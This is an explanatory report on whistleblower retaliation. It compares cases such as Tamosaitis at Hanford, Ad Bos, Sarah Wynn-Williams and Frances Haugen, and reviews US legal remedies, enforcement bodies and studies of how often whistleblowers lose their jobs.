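Hanford, in Washington state, once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Tamosaitis was the research and technology manager for a plant designed to turn Hanford's radioactive waste into glass. The Energy Department was paying for the plant, Bechtel was building it, and Tamosaitis worked for Bechtel's main subcontractor, URS.

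Tamosaitis believed that the system for mixing the waste was flawed. He warned that explosive hydrogen could build up in the tanks and that plutonium could clump together and start a nuclear reaction. Bechtel had declared the mixing problem resolved by June 2010, according to a case summary by Quimbee. Tamosaitis raised his concerns again at a managers' meeting on 1 July, and URS removed him from the project the next day.

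On 16 July Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at defense nuclear sites. Its staff interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. The Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) concluded that managers at the plant discouraged technical dissent, especially when it threatened the budget or schedule. By then Tamosaitis was sitting in a basement cubicle "with no meaningful work", which many colleagues saw as a warning. Several witnesses said that raising costly safety issues hurt a person's career.

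The board found that the project already knew about the technical issues Tamosaitis had listed and was tracking them, and it left his claim of retaliation to others. His warning therefore revealed less than some press accounts suggest. But tracking the issues did not mean they were solved, and the Energy Department later ordered a full-scale test of the mixing system. Steven Chu, the energy secretary, also stopped construction of two of the plant's main buildings. The Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015) dates the halt to 2013, while the trade magazine ENR dates it to 2012.

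Tamosaitis lost his post two weeks before he wrote to the safety board, so the letter cannot have caused his removal. His objections at the meeting are the likely reason. The letter may have contributed to how URS treated him later. *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (ExchangeMonitor, 2015) quotes his lawyer as saying that URS gave him no meaningful work for 15 months and laid him off in 2013. By then he had also complained to the Labor Department and sued. Before the layoff, URS had offered him other positions, all of which required him to move.

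URS argued that it had only done what its customer wanted. A federal appeals court rejected that defence in November 2014 and ruled that Tamosaitis could take his case to a jury, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The judges noted emails showing that Bechtel and the Energy Department had been "extremely unhappy" with him, Courthouse News reported. In August 2015 AECOM, which had bought URS, agreed to pay $4.1 million to settle the case before trial. It said that it "strongly disagrees that it retaliated" and wanted to avoid the cost of litigation.

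Tamosaitis's $4.1 million settlement was exceptionally large for Hanford, but it could not order his reinstatement. He was 68 and told the Los Angeles Times that he was anxious to return to his career after a four-year gap. Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist fired by another Hanford contractor in 2011, won $30,000 and an order for reinstatement. The safety board closed its recommendation in July 2019 after deciding that the Energy Department had dealt with the underlying causes.

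### Ad Bos and the Dutch construction cartel

Ad Bos was a technical director at Koop Tjuchem, a Dutch construction company. He kept a copy of its shadow accounts, which recorded secret payments among contractors that had fixed the winners and prices of public works contracts in advance. He approached the authorities first, with little result, and in November 2001 the television programme Zembla broadcast his story.

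The Dutch parliament opened a formal inquiry, with power to question witnesses under oath, and Bos testified in 2002. The inquiry's report, published that December, confirmed that illegal agreements were widespread in the industry. The competition authority later fined hundreds of companies.

Bos had already left Koop Tjuchem when he went public, but his disclosure kept him from getting another job in construction. He lost his livelihood and lived for years in a camper van. Prosecutors also treated him as a suspect in the bribery investigation because he had been a manager while the company was breaking the law. Insiders with the best evidence often have this problem, since they had access to it through work they now say was corrupt. Bos clearly meets the conditions of accuracy and receipt. The case that he lost his career rests on his exclusion from an industry, which leaves no dismissal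 letter and which no single company has to justify.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. On 9 April 2025, she testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, a month after publishing a memoir, *Careless People*. Her claims need to be assessed one by one because the evidence for them varies so much.

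Internal documents support her claim that Facebook developed censorship tools in the hope of entering China. Meta does not deny that it wanted to enter the country, but says this was public knowledge at the time and that it does not operate its services there today. A leaked document reported in the press in 2017 also supports part of what she said about teenagers, namely that Facebook had studied when young users felt insecure or worthless. The company said at the time that it had never offered advertisers a way to target people by their emotional state, and the document does not settle whether it had.

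Other claims depend more heavily on her word. She testified that Facebook restricted the account of Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident living in the United States, under pressure from Beijing. Facebook acknowledged acting against the account but said that Guo had published other people's personal information. She also said that executives had been willing to give the Chinese government access to user data, including Americans' data. Meta denies this and called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". Because the service never launched in China, it is hard to know what the company would have handed over.

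Her case therefore meets the accuracy condition for her claims about the censorship project, but her most serious allegations remain unresolved, so the evidence neither fully vindicates nor discredits her.

Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams almost eight years before the hearing, so her testimony did not cause the dismissal. She says the company dismissed her after she complained of sexual harassment by a superior. Meta says she performed poorly and behaved badly towards colleagues, and that an investigation found her complaint unfounded.

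The more recent dispute is about a severance agreement Wynn-Williams signed in 2017, in which she promised not to disparage the company. In March 2025 Meta obtained an emergency order from a private arbitrator that barred her from promoting the book or making disparaging remarks. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true. At the April hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 for each public statement. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British MP, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams was facing financial ruin. Meta answered that the $50,000 applied to each material breach of an agreement she had entered voluntarily, and that she had not yet had to pay anything.

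The threat has an effect even if she never pays. The order did not stop the book, which became a bestseller, but it kept the person best able to defend its contents from doing so in public.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen worked on Facebook's efforts against election misinformation and left in May 2021, after about two years. Before leaving, she copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. Lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, helped her file complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. The Wall Street Journal published articles based on the documents in September. Haugen identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee two days later.

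Frances Haugen said that Facebook knew its products harmed some users and put growth ahead of fixing those products. The best-known document she disclosed was an internal slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook did not dispute that the research was genuine, but objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues and that many girls said Instagram helped them with other problems. This objection fairly corrects the slide's wording but leaves the finding in place. Haugen's judgement about the company's motives was harder to prove, and Mark Zuckerberg rejected it.

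Facebook questioned Haugen's standing, pointing out that she managed no staff and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. But a company executive had already told the same subcommittee that Facebook would not retaliate against her for speaking to it. Haugen went on to testify to the British and European parliaments, founded an organisation to press for safer social media, and published a memoir in 2023. She no longer worked for a large technology company, but she had left by choice and built a public career on her disclosures.

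### Comparing the six

| Person | Documents | Outside support | Money | Departure | Recipient's use of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald | Company's written advice against launch | Commission and Congress | Kept his salary | Stayed until 2001 | Strong: threat to contracts |
| Boisjoly | Memos, given to the commission | Commission and Congress | 60% of salary for a time | Left about five months after first testifying | Strong, but he still left |
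| Tamosaitis | Written list of concerns | Safety board, lawyer | $4.1 million after five years | Removed before he wrote to the board | Investigated and recommended |
| Bos | Shadow accounts | Television programme | Lost his livelihood | Had already left | Strong against the industry, little for him |
| Wynn-Williams | Internal papers on some claims | Senators, publisher | Book income, threatened penalties | Dismissed in 2017 | Public hearing |
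| Haugen | Thousands of pages | Lawyers and press in place beforehand | Savings | Left by choice first | Public hearing |

Documents helped all six to be believed, but they did not protect anyone's career. Bos had some of the strongest evidence in the group and suffered one of the worst outcomes. Documents can also increase the risk to the whistleblower. Boisjoly's memos angered his managers, and the shadow accounts came from a company where Bos had been a manager.

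Leaving first also explains little by itself. Haugen and Bos had both left before they went public, but their lives afterwards were very different. Haugen had lawyers and a newspaper working with her before the company knew she was the source. She told an interviewer that she would be fine financially for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. Her skills were useful to many employers and campaigns, whereas Bos's experience was in an industry whose main companies he had just exposed. The terms of departure matter too. Wynn-Williams had left Meta years before she went public, but her exit agreement still gave the company a way to act against her.

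Money helps whistleblowers mostly when it arrives early. Tamosaitis received far more than most whistleblowers can expect, but only after five years, when he was near normal retirement age. Boisjoly's disability pay had a fixed end date.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found retaliation in 57–67% of a larger set of famous cases, but selection bias affects both that figure and these six cases.

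The clearest difference was whether the body that received the disclosure was willing to use its power, and this helped only where the employer had something to lose. Thiokol depended on NASA contracts, and it changed course within weeks once members of Congress threatened those contracts. URS also depended on government work, but the government department paying for the plant was itself unhappy with Tamosaitis, and the safety board that took his side could only make recommendations. The Senate could give Wynn-Williams a hearing but had no say in a private arbitration. Even at Thiokol, the protection lasted only while people in Washington were watching, and McDonald got his make-work assignments in the 1990s, after they had stopped.

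## How careers are ended, and what legal remedies recover

Thiokol gave its engineers their duties back because members of Congress threatened its contracts. Most whistleblowers have no such backing and must rely on the law. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal statutes. But each statute protects only certain employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients, and some of the most effective ways to end a career fall outside nearly all of these statutes.

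### The right to speak and the right to sue

US federal employees have had a legal right to inform Congress since 1912. The Lloyd–La Follette Act overrode orders from Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Taft, who had barred employees from approaching legislators except through their department heads. Under the Act, the right to give information to Congress "may not be interfered with or denied", but employees cannot sue officials who interfere. More than a century later, POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* called on legislators to let them sue.

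The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 prohibited reprisals against federal employees who disclose wrongdoing and created the Office of Special Counsel to investigate such reprisals. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) quotes a Senate report's finding that by 1989 the office had not brought a single case to correct a reprisal against a whistleblower since 1979. One former Special Counsel had advised whistleblowers, "Don't put your head up, because it will get blown off."

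The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made the Office of Special Counsel independent. It also let employees take their own claims to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees. Administrative judges hear cases first, and the Board, which should have three members, reviews their decisions.

Even so, the law had large gaps in 2010. It did not protect employees who reported wrongdoing to the wrongdoer, or who reported it through normal channels as part of their job. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 closed both gaps, allowed damages for harm beyond lost pay, and required government secrecy agreements to state that they do not override whistleblowers' rights. Employees whose main job is to investigate and report wrongdoing still face a heavier burden of proof than others.

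No single statute protects all private-sector employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers people at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. They have 180 days to complain to OSHA, and can go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided the case within another 180 days. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets a whistleblower go straight to court and claim double back pay.

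In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. He also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. Most whistleblowers tell a manager first, and reprisals often begin then, before Dodd-Frank protects them. The law also doesn't protect someone who tells a congressional committee but not the SEC.

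Retaliating against a whistleblower can also be a crime. Since 2002, anyone who deliberately harms a person's livelihood for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime has faced up to ten years in prison. But only a prosecutor can bring the charge, and a conviction does not restore the job. The law does not normally cover information given to a congressional committee, or much of the mismanagement that whistleblowers report, because that mismanagement is not a crime.

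The British Parliament can treat the punishment of a witness as contempt. Hood's case showed that this power lets members humiliate an employer but not reinstate an employee. Under the 1892 Act that followed, a court can award the witness compensation for lost wages and position, but only if it first convicts the employer of a criminal offence under the Act.

### What each side has to prove

A US federal employee who claims retaliation usually has to complain to the Office of Special Counsel first. The employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board once the office closes its investigation, or after 120 days if it has not finished. The case has two stages before the Board.

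At the first stage, the employee must show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to a "personnel action", meaning a dismissal, demotion, transfer or other decision that the law lets employees challenge. The employee must have had reasonable grounds to believe there was wrongdoing, but does not have to have been right. The disclosure does not have to be the main reason for the action. The employee can prove that it contributed by showing that the responsible official knew about it and acted soon afterwards, which the Board generally takes to mean within a year or two.

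The burden then moves to the agency, which must show that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This requires a higher standard of proof, "clear and convincing" evidence, which must give the judge a firm belief that the agency's account is true. Judges consider how strong the agency's stated reasons were, how strong a motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had disclosed nothing.

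Sarbanes-Oxley cases follow the same two stages. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the employee need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. A similar rule would have helped Fitzgerald in 1973.

Members of the armed forces have a much harder task. In January 2020, Hempowicz told a House subcommittee in *The State of Whistleblower Protections and Ideas for Reform* that service members had to prove that the action against them would not have happened without their disclosure. In 2026, POGO was still asking Congress to change this requirement.

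These rules favour the employee, but a whistleblower who was right can still lose. Suppose an engineer at a federal agency tells a Senate committee that managers have been signing off dam inspections that nobody carried out. An audit later confirms it. Two months after the testimony, the agency's annual review of government payment cards finds that the engineer charged $2,300 of personal purchases to one. The director, who watched the testimony, dismisses the engineer and emails a deputy, "At last".

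The engineer gets through the first stage easily because the testimony was a protected disclosure, the director knew about it, and the dismissal came soon afterwards. The agency then shows that the purchases were real, that the check covered all staff, and that in the previous six years it had dismissed seven of the eight employees who misused cards on that scale. None of the eight had disclosed anything. Although the email proves that the director was glad of the chance to retaliate, the judge is firmly convinced that the agency would have dismissed the engineer anyway, and so awards nothing. The law has no partial remedy for a mixed motive. If the agency had merely suspended most of the eight, the engineer would probably have won on the same facts.

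The evidence that decided this case was in the employer's files, as is usual. Evidence of what the employer knew can be just as hard to get. For instance, the Taxpayer First Act lets people who report tax fraud complain to OSHA about retaliation. But *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials said secrecy law forbids them to confirm to OSHA that the person gave the IRS information.

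### Taking away the work, the good record or the post

An employer can take away a person's duties without changing their title or salary, as URS did to Tamosaitis. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply* (Eisenstadt and Pacella, 2018) reports that executives at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, moved Sherron Watkins to another office and refused to assign her work after she reported accounting irregularities to the chairman. This kind of retaliation is hard to prove because managers reassign people all the time and need not write down why. Federal employees can challenge a significant change in their duties or working conditions, but not mere unfriendliness from colleagues. A judge can order the agency to give the work back, but by then the person may have missed several years of it.

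Building a record of poor performance takes longer, and gives the employer a reason for a later dismissal. Appraisals are largely matters of opinion, and the person's work may have worsened during months of conflict. The best evidence of retaliation is a sharp fall from earlier ratings, as happened to Diem-Thi Le and Bunnatine Greenhouse. Appraisals count as personnel actions, and a settlement can correct them. Government Executive (2024) reported that the Air Force agreed to pay one employee $47,000, raise a performance evaluation and remove derogatory material from management files, though the employee was not necessarily a whistleblower. Correcting the file does not restore a promotion that has since gone to someone else.

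A claim can also fail before anyone examines the appraisals. In the Federal Circuit's *Winfield v. Navy* (2025), a Navy employee argued that whistleblowing had affected one or more of his appraisals. The Office of Special Counsel closed its investigation in 2022 without finding retaliation. The administrative judge then ruled that he had not shown he had made a protected disclosure.

An employer can remove someone without criticising them by abolishing their post, as the Air Force did with Fitzgerald's. The employer can cite its budget, and other people may lose their jobs in the same cut. Few of these disputes get a ruling on the merits. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) records 72 decided appeals against reductions in force. Judges dismissed 59, the parties settled 11, and 2 reached a decision on the merits. Judges may dismiss an appeal because it is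 late, withdrawn or outside the Board's powers, so a dismissal does not mean that the employee was wrong.

Employees may soon have to take more of these disputes to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, instead of the Board. At the end of July 2026 the Office completed four regulations that would let it decide several types of employee appeal, as Wagner reported in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026). The Office answers to the President, who also controls the agencies making the cuts.

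### Investigations and security clearances

An employer can punish a whistleblower by investigating them, even if it finds nothing. The investigation takes months, the whistleblower has to pay legal fees, and colleagues learn that the person is under suspicion. If the employer does find something, it has a true reason to dismiss them. The Cambrian Railway's directors did this when they went back through Hood's old pay sheets. A retaliatory motive is hard to prove because every organisation has to look into allegations against its staff, including false ones.

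The law offers only a weak remedy for retaliatory investigations. Hempowicz testified that the Department of Veterans Affairs was the only part of the federal government where such an investigation officially counted as whistleblower retaliation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most of the Board's rulings, held in *Sistek v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2020) that an investigation alone is not a personnel action under the general law. It can still serve as evidence when a punishment follows. An employee who is questioned for a year and then cleared may therefore have no personnel action to challenge.

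Losing a security clearance is worse, because many government and contractor jobs require one. The agency revokes the clearance, then dismisses the person for not having it. The reasons may be secret, and judges are reluctant to second-guess them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. The Board noted in 2010 that employees could not challenge a revocation under whistleblower law even when it led to their dismissal.

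Intelligence employees have a separate system with weak enforcement. *An Overview of Whistleblower Protections* (Dinoso and Jencka) notes that the 1998 law on how they can report urgent concerns does not protect them from retaliation. Later rules forbid retaliation, but the last stage of review is a panel of three inspectors general that can only make recommendations, which the head of the agency can ignore.

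Hempowicz gave the example of Mike Helms, an Army intelligence specialist wounded in Iraq. Helms disclosed that the Army had repeatedly denied him medical treatment, and the Army revoked his clearance. In 2010 the Defense Department's inspector general upheld his complaint of retaliation, but no adequate procedure then existed for reversing the revocation. A 2012 presidential directive told the agencies to create one, but the intelligence inspector general refused to review his case under it.

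### Contracts that impose silence

Employers often ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which protect confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism. A departing employee may have to sign one to receive severance pay. The threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the employer never sues, so there may be no act of retaliation to complain about.

GAO examined these contracts in a March 2026 report, grouping both kinds together as "NDAs". It interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that deal with disclosures. Most of the specialists said vague or overly broad agreements discourage people from reporting wrongdoing, even when no court would enforce them. Employees may not know a clause is unenforceable, and finding out can mean paying a lawyer. GAO chose the organisations for their experience, so its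 findings explain how the deterrent works but don't measure how many people it stops.

The most concrete evidence came from officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and anticompetitive conduct. They said that some people had refused or limited their cooperation with investigations because of an agreement they had signed. Some agreements also require the people who sign them to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. Officials said that people sometimes warned the company under investigation before answering the FTC's questions, which gave the company time to prepare its answers and shape testimony.

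Protection depends on which agency the person contacts. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The SEC brought a record 11 enforcement actions against such obstruction in fiscal 2024, and the largest penalty it has imposed under the rule is $18 million. OSHA will not approve the settlement of a retaliation complaint if the terms stop the employee from talking to the government. The FTC has declared that clauses are unenforceable if they obstruct its investigations, but it has no power to protect the people who inform it, and OSHA cannot take their retaliation complaints.

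None of this is much help to someone who wants to speak in public. The SEC's rule protects communication with the SEC, not a book or an interview. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, goes further by barring employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work. But it does not clearly protect the disclosure of a serious danger that breaks no law.

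### Later employers

A whistleblower who wins a case against a former employer may still not find another job. Rejected applicants rarely learn why, and a recruiter who has read about the case in the press does not have to mention it. Eisenstadt and Pacella compared whistleblower statutes with the main US civil rights laws, which explicitly protect job applicants. They found no explicit protection for applicants in Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank or the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government.

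A few protections narrow the gap slightly. The federal whistleblower law covers applicants for government jobs, and the Labor Department's rules under Sarbanes-Oxley define "employee" to include applicants, though the statute does not. Courts disagree about whether the False Claims Act lets people sue a former employer for blacklisting them after they leave, with one federal appeals court ruling in 2018 that it does not and another ruling in 2021 that it does. Even the 2021 ruling helps only against the former employer, and only if the whistleblower can identify something that employer did.

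Federal employees can face a similar limit after dismissal. In *Young v. Department of Defense* (2025), summarised in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report November 18 2025* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that the whistleblower statute did not cover actions that came after the employee's termination. The decision does not set a precedent, but legal remedies are still weakest after dismissal, when a whistleblower's career depends on finding new work, and no tribunal can order an industry to hire someone.

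### How often claims succeed, how long they take and what they pay

Most claims end without a ruling on whether retaliation took place.

| Body and period | Cases counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board: administrative judges, fiscal 2025 | 512 whistleblower appeals | 330 dismissed, 88 settled, 94 decided on the merits |
| Merit Systems Protection Board: members, fiscal 2025 | 73 petitions to review such decisions | 23 granted, 40 denied, 10 dismissed |
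| OSHA, fiscal 2018–2023, from GAO | 4,773 outcomes favourable to the employee | 203 findings of retaliation, 4,570 settlements |
| SEC, 2011 to November 2024, from GAO | 37 enforcement actions over the treatment of whistleblowers | 5 for retaliation, 32 for impeding reports |

The Board publishes the results of its judges' merits decisions by agency, not by type of appeal, so the success rate for whistleblowers has to be estimated. At most 36% of the 512 could have won or settled at this stage, and that assumes employees won all 94 merits decisions. The real figure is probably much lower. Excluding appeals against the Office of Personnel Management, nearly all of which concern pensions, judges decided 518 appeals of every type on the merits that year and overturned or reduced the agency's action in 64, or 12%. If whistleblowers did equally well, they won about 12 of the 94. With the 88 settlements,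 roughly one in five of the 512 would have won or settled.

That estimate has weaknesses. Whistleblower cases have their own burden of proof, so their success rate could be higher or lower. Some dismissed appeals return later. A settlement may be generous, or it may be a small payment to end a weak claim. The figures also don't show whether the claimants had been right about the wrongdoing, and they leave out people who never filed.

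OSHA's figures count only favourable outcomes, not total complaints, so they don't give a success rate. Among those outcomes, settlements outnumbered formal findings of retaliation by more than 22 to 1. An employee who settles gets money sooner but gets no official finding of retaliation, which might have helped with the next employer.

Delay is itself a form of reprisal, because an employer can usually wait longer than a person without a salary. Winfield took his case to the Board in August 2022, and the Federal Circuit issued its opinion three years later. Trevor Murray lost his job at the bank UBS in 2012, and a jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict, the Supreme Court reversed that decision in its 2024 ruling, and the appeals court threw out the verdict again in February 2025 on different grounds. Both cases went to appeal, so they ran longer than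 most.

Temporary relief could make such delays bearable, but employees seldom get it. Hempowicz urged Congress to guarantee it to anyone who could show early on that retaliation was likely. In fiscal 2025 the Board's judges decided only 28 requests to suspend an action in whistleblower cases, and its members decided 10 requests from the Office of Special Counsel. Federal employees also have no right to a jury trial, unlike employees of federal contractors.

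A successful claimant can recover back pay, legal fees and in some cases damages, and a tribunal may order reinstatement. The SEC can penalise a company and ask a court to order it to change its conduct, but it cannot reverse a dismissal, so the employee has to sue separately to get a job or wages back. Shelly Doss, the Hanford environmental specialist, won an order for reinstatement and a small award. Greenhouse and Tamosaitis received far larger settlements, but these did not return them to their posts.

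The SEC also pays rewards to whistleblowers whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, whether or not they suffered retaliation. It had paid more than $2.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, according to GAO, and 47 people received awards that year. Someone who lost a career for reporting a danger that led to no fine would receive no award.

### The enforcement bodies since 2025

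For federal employees, all these rights depend on two small agencies, and both have had trouble functioning. From 2017 to 2022, the Board lacked the two members it needs for a quorum. By January 2020 it had no members, and more than 2,000 cases were waiting. Administrative judges kept hearing appeals, but nobody could review their decisions, so an agency that lost could petition for review and leave the employee waiting for years.

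In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger, who had a five-year term. Dellinger sued and at first kept the post, using it to challenge the mass dismissal of recently hired federal employees. He left when an appeals court declined to keep him in office during the lawsuit. The Hill reported that the Office of Special Counsel then changed its positions in cases before the Board.

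Trump first made Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, acting head of the office, although Collins's department generates more complaints to it than any other agency. Jamieson Greer, another cabinet member, followed. In fiscal 2025 the office referred 27 of 2,535 whistleblower disclosures for investigation, about 1%, according to an employment law firm's analysis cited by POGO. Those disclosures reported wrongdoing rather than retaliation, and the fiscal year began four months before Dellinger's dismissal. But the office also lowered its target from 60 referrals in fiscal 2024 to 20 in fiscal 2026.

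The Office of Special Counsel again has a permanent head, Charles Baldis, whom the Senate confirmed in August 2026, according to the office's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026). Baldis had been Greer's senior counsel at the office and had earlier worked for Senator Charles Grassley, who defended the FDA's David Graham.

Trump also dismissed Cathy Harris, the Board's only Democrat, in February 2025, which left the Board without a quorum again as its workload was growing. Its judges decided 9,048 appeals in fiscal 2025, up from 4,182 the year before, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2024* (2025). Employees still in their probationary period brought 3,535 of the 2025 appeals. Judges dismissed 99% of those, the rest settled, and none reached a decision on the merits.

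The Board regained its quorum in October 2025, when James Woodruff joined Henry Kerner, but with only two members it can't decide a case if either recuses himself. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that in about 40% of appeals from administrative judges' decisions since then, a recusal had left the judge's decision standing by default. Kerner had been Special Counsel, which created possible conflicts of interest, and nearly all of his more than 100 recusals involved whistleblower retaliation.

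Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, accused the Board of "rubber-stamping" its judges' decisions. A Board spokesman replied that many of the recusals came from the backlog that built up while the Board lacked a quorum, and that the rate would fall. That may be right, since the conflicts come mostly from cases that passed through the Office of Special Counsel while Kerner ran it. A lower rate would not help employees whose cases have already ended this way. They can still appeal to the Federal Circuit, but the Board had won more than 90% of its cases there in recent years.

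In August 2026 the Senate made Woodruff chairman of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), and Kerner became vice chairman. Both are Republicans, and the third seat was still empty, according to FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause, as Newhouse reported in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (2026). The next day it declined to hear Harris's case, so she will not get her seat back through the courts, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The President can now dismiss board members at will, and they know this when they decide claims against agencies run by his appointees.

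Some employees may lose access to both bodies. In February 2026 the administration completed a rule, known as Schedule Policy/Career, that lets agencies reclassify employees whose work influences policy. Reclassified employees cannot take a retaliation claim to the Office of Special Counsel or the Board. The rule tells agencies to set their own standards for protecting whistleblowers, so these employees would have to ask for protection from the agency they accuse of punishing them. POGO, which opposes the rule, expects it to affect tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Opponents have challenged the rule in court.

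## Studies of known whistleblowers

Tribunal records leave out whistleblowers who never file a claim. To include more of them, researchers have gathered samples of known whistleblowers from news archives, fraud settlements, advocacy groups and lists of famous cases. Some of the most repeated percentages about whistleblowers come from these studies, and those percentages usually measure something narrower than they seem to.

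### How many lost their jobs

The 82% figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), a study of how alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. The researchers began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. They kept only those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After some smaller exclusions, 216 cases remained. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who had first exposed the fraud, and found that it was an employee in 27 cases.

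In ten of those 27 cases, the public never learned the employee's name. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), the employee had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Dyck and colleagues present this as the employees' allegation in their introduction, but later state it as fact.

The 14 cases vary widely. One is Weston Smith, an executive at the healthcare company HealthSouth, who received a 27-month sentence for his own part in the fraud. Another is Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, who left soon after forcing it to reveal its problems and was running another company within a year. Leaving both out would barely change the percentage, since 12 of the remaining 15 cases would still count. But a percentage that includes both men is a poor measure of how many people lost a career for disclosing. The 17 cases also involve fewer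 than 17 people, because one man, Donald McLendon, appears under two companies.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. In 29% of the 17 cases, the employee had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether companies had dismissed these employees for complaining internally, or whether the employees had exposed the fraud in revenge for a dismissal they thought unjust.

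The same study has stronger evidence on auditors because it includes a comparison group. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where some other outsider exposed it. The study has no such comparison for employees, some of whom might have lost their jobs in the scandal even if a journalist had broken the story.

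*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) also reported 82%, but for a much broader measure. With help from Justice Department officials, the researchers identified 17 cases against drug companies that settled between January 2001 and March 2009. All were qui tam suits, which private individuals bring under the False Claims Act for a share of what the government recovers. The researchers found 42 whistleblowers in these cases and interviewed 26 of them, typically for about 40 minutes. Twenty-two of the 26 were insiders, meaning employees of the company they accused.

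Eighteen of the 22 insiders (82%) said their company had put pressure on them after they complained. Some said that colleagues stopped speaking to them or that their sales territories suddenly became harder to work. Others described threats, and four said the company had tried to win them over, for instance by offering a promotion or money. Only five (23%) reported losing their jobs as a form of pressure. The two 82% figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

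Another common figure is that 69% of whistleblowers lose their jobs or have to retire. Tech Worker Handbook's *Job and Financial Security*, a guide for technology employees considering speaking out, lists it beside a 64% rate of blacklisting and credits both to a law journal. The 69% comes from a survey that Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published in 1999. Asked in Down To Earth's 2005 interview *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* how the whistleblowers had been found, Rothschild first mentioned a brief article in *Parade* magazine in the early 1990s. Readers who had lost a job would have had the most reason to respond to such an article.

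The overall rate of job loss among whistleblowers also depends on how many of them went outside their organisation. On the British advice line that Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied, fewer than a fifth of attempts to raise a concern went outside. A sample with many more external reports could have a much higher rate of job loss, even if the risks of internal and external reporting were the same in both samples. The 69% figure is therefore a poor guide for a tech worker deciding whether to tell a manager about a problem.

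### Why one study gives ranges

To avoid choosing cases by hand, Beri and Baker drew 30 at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, using only cases from 1970 onwards. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, answering 58 questions about it from interviews, news reports and academic work.

The sources often did not settle the answer, so the study calculated a lower percentage that counted every unknown case as a no and a higher one that counted it as a yes. The sources showed retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases, or 57%, and left three more unclear. Counting those three as retaliation brings the total to 20, or 67%.

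The same method gives 27–37% for harassment, 20–30% for unjust dismissal, and 13–23% for death threats. Even among famous whistleblowers, the researchers could confirm an unjust dismissal in only about one case in five. The lower figures are conservative, because the researchers preferred to leave a field empty rather than guess, and news reports may not mention how someone left a job.

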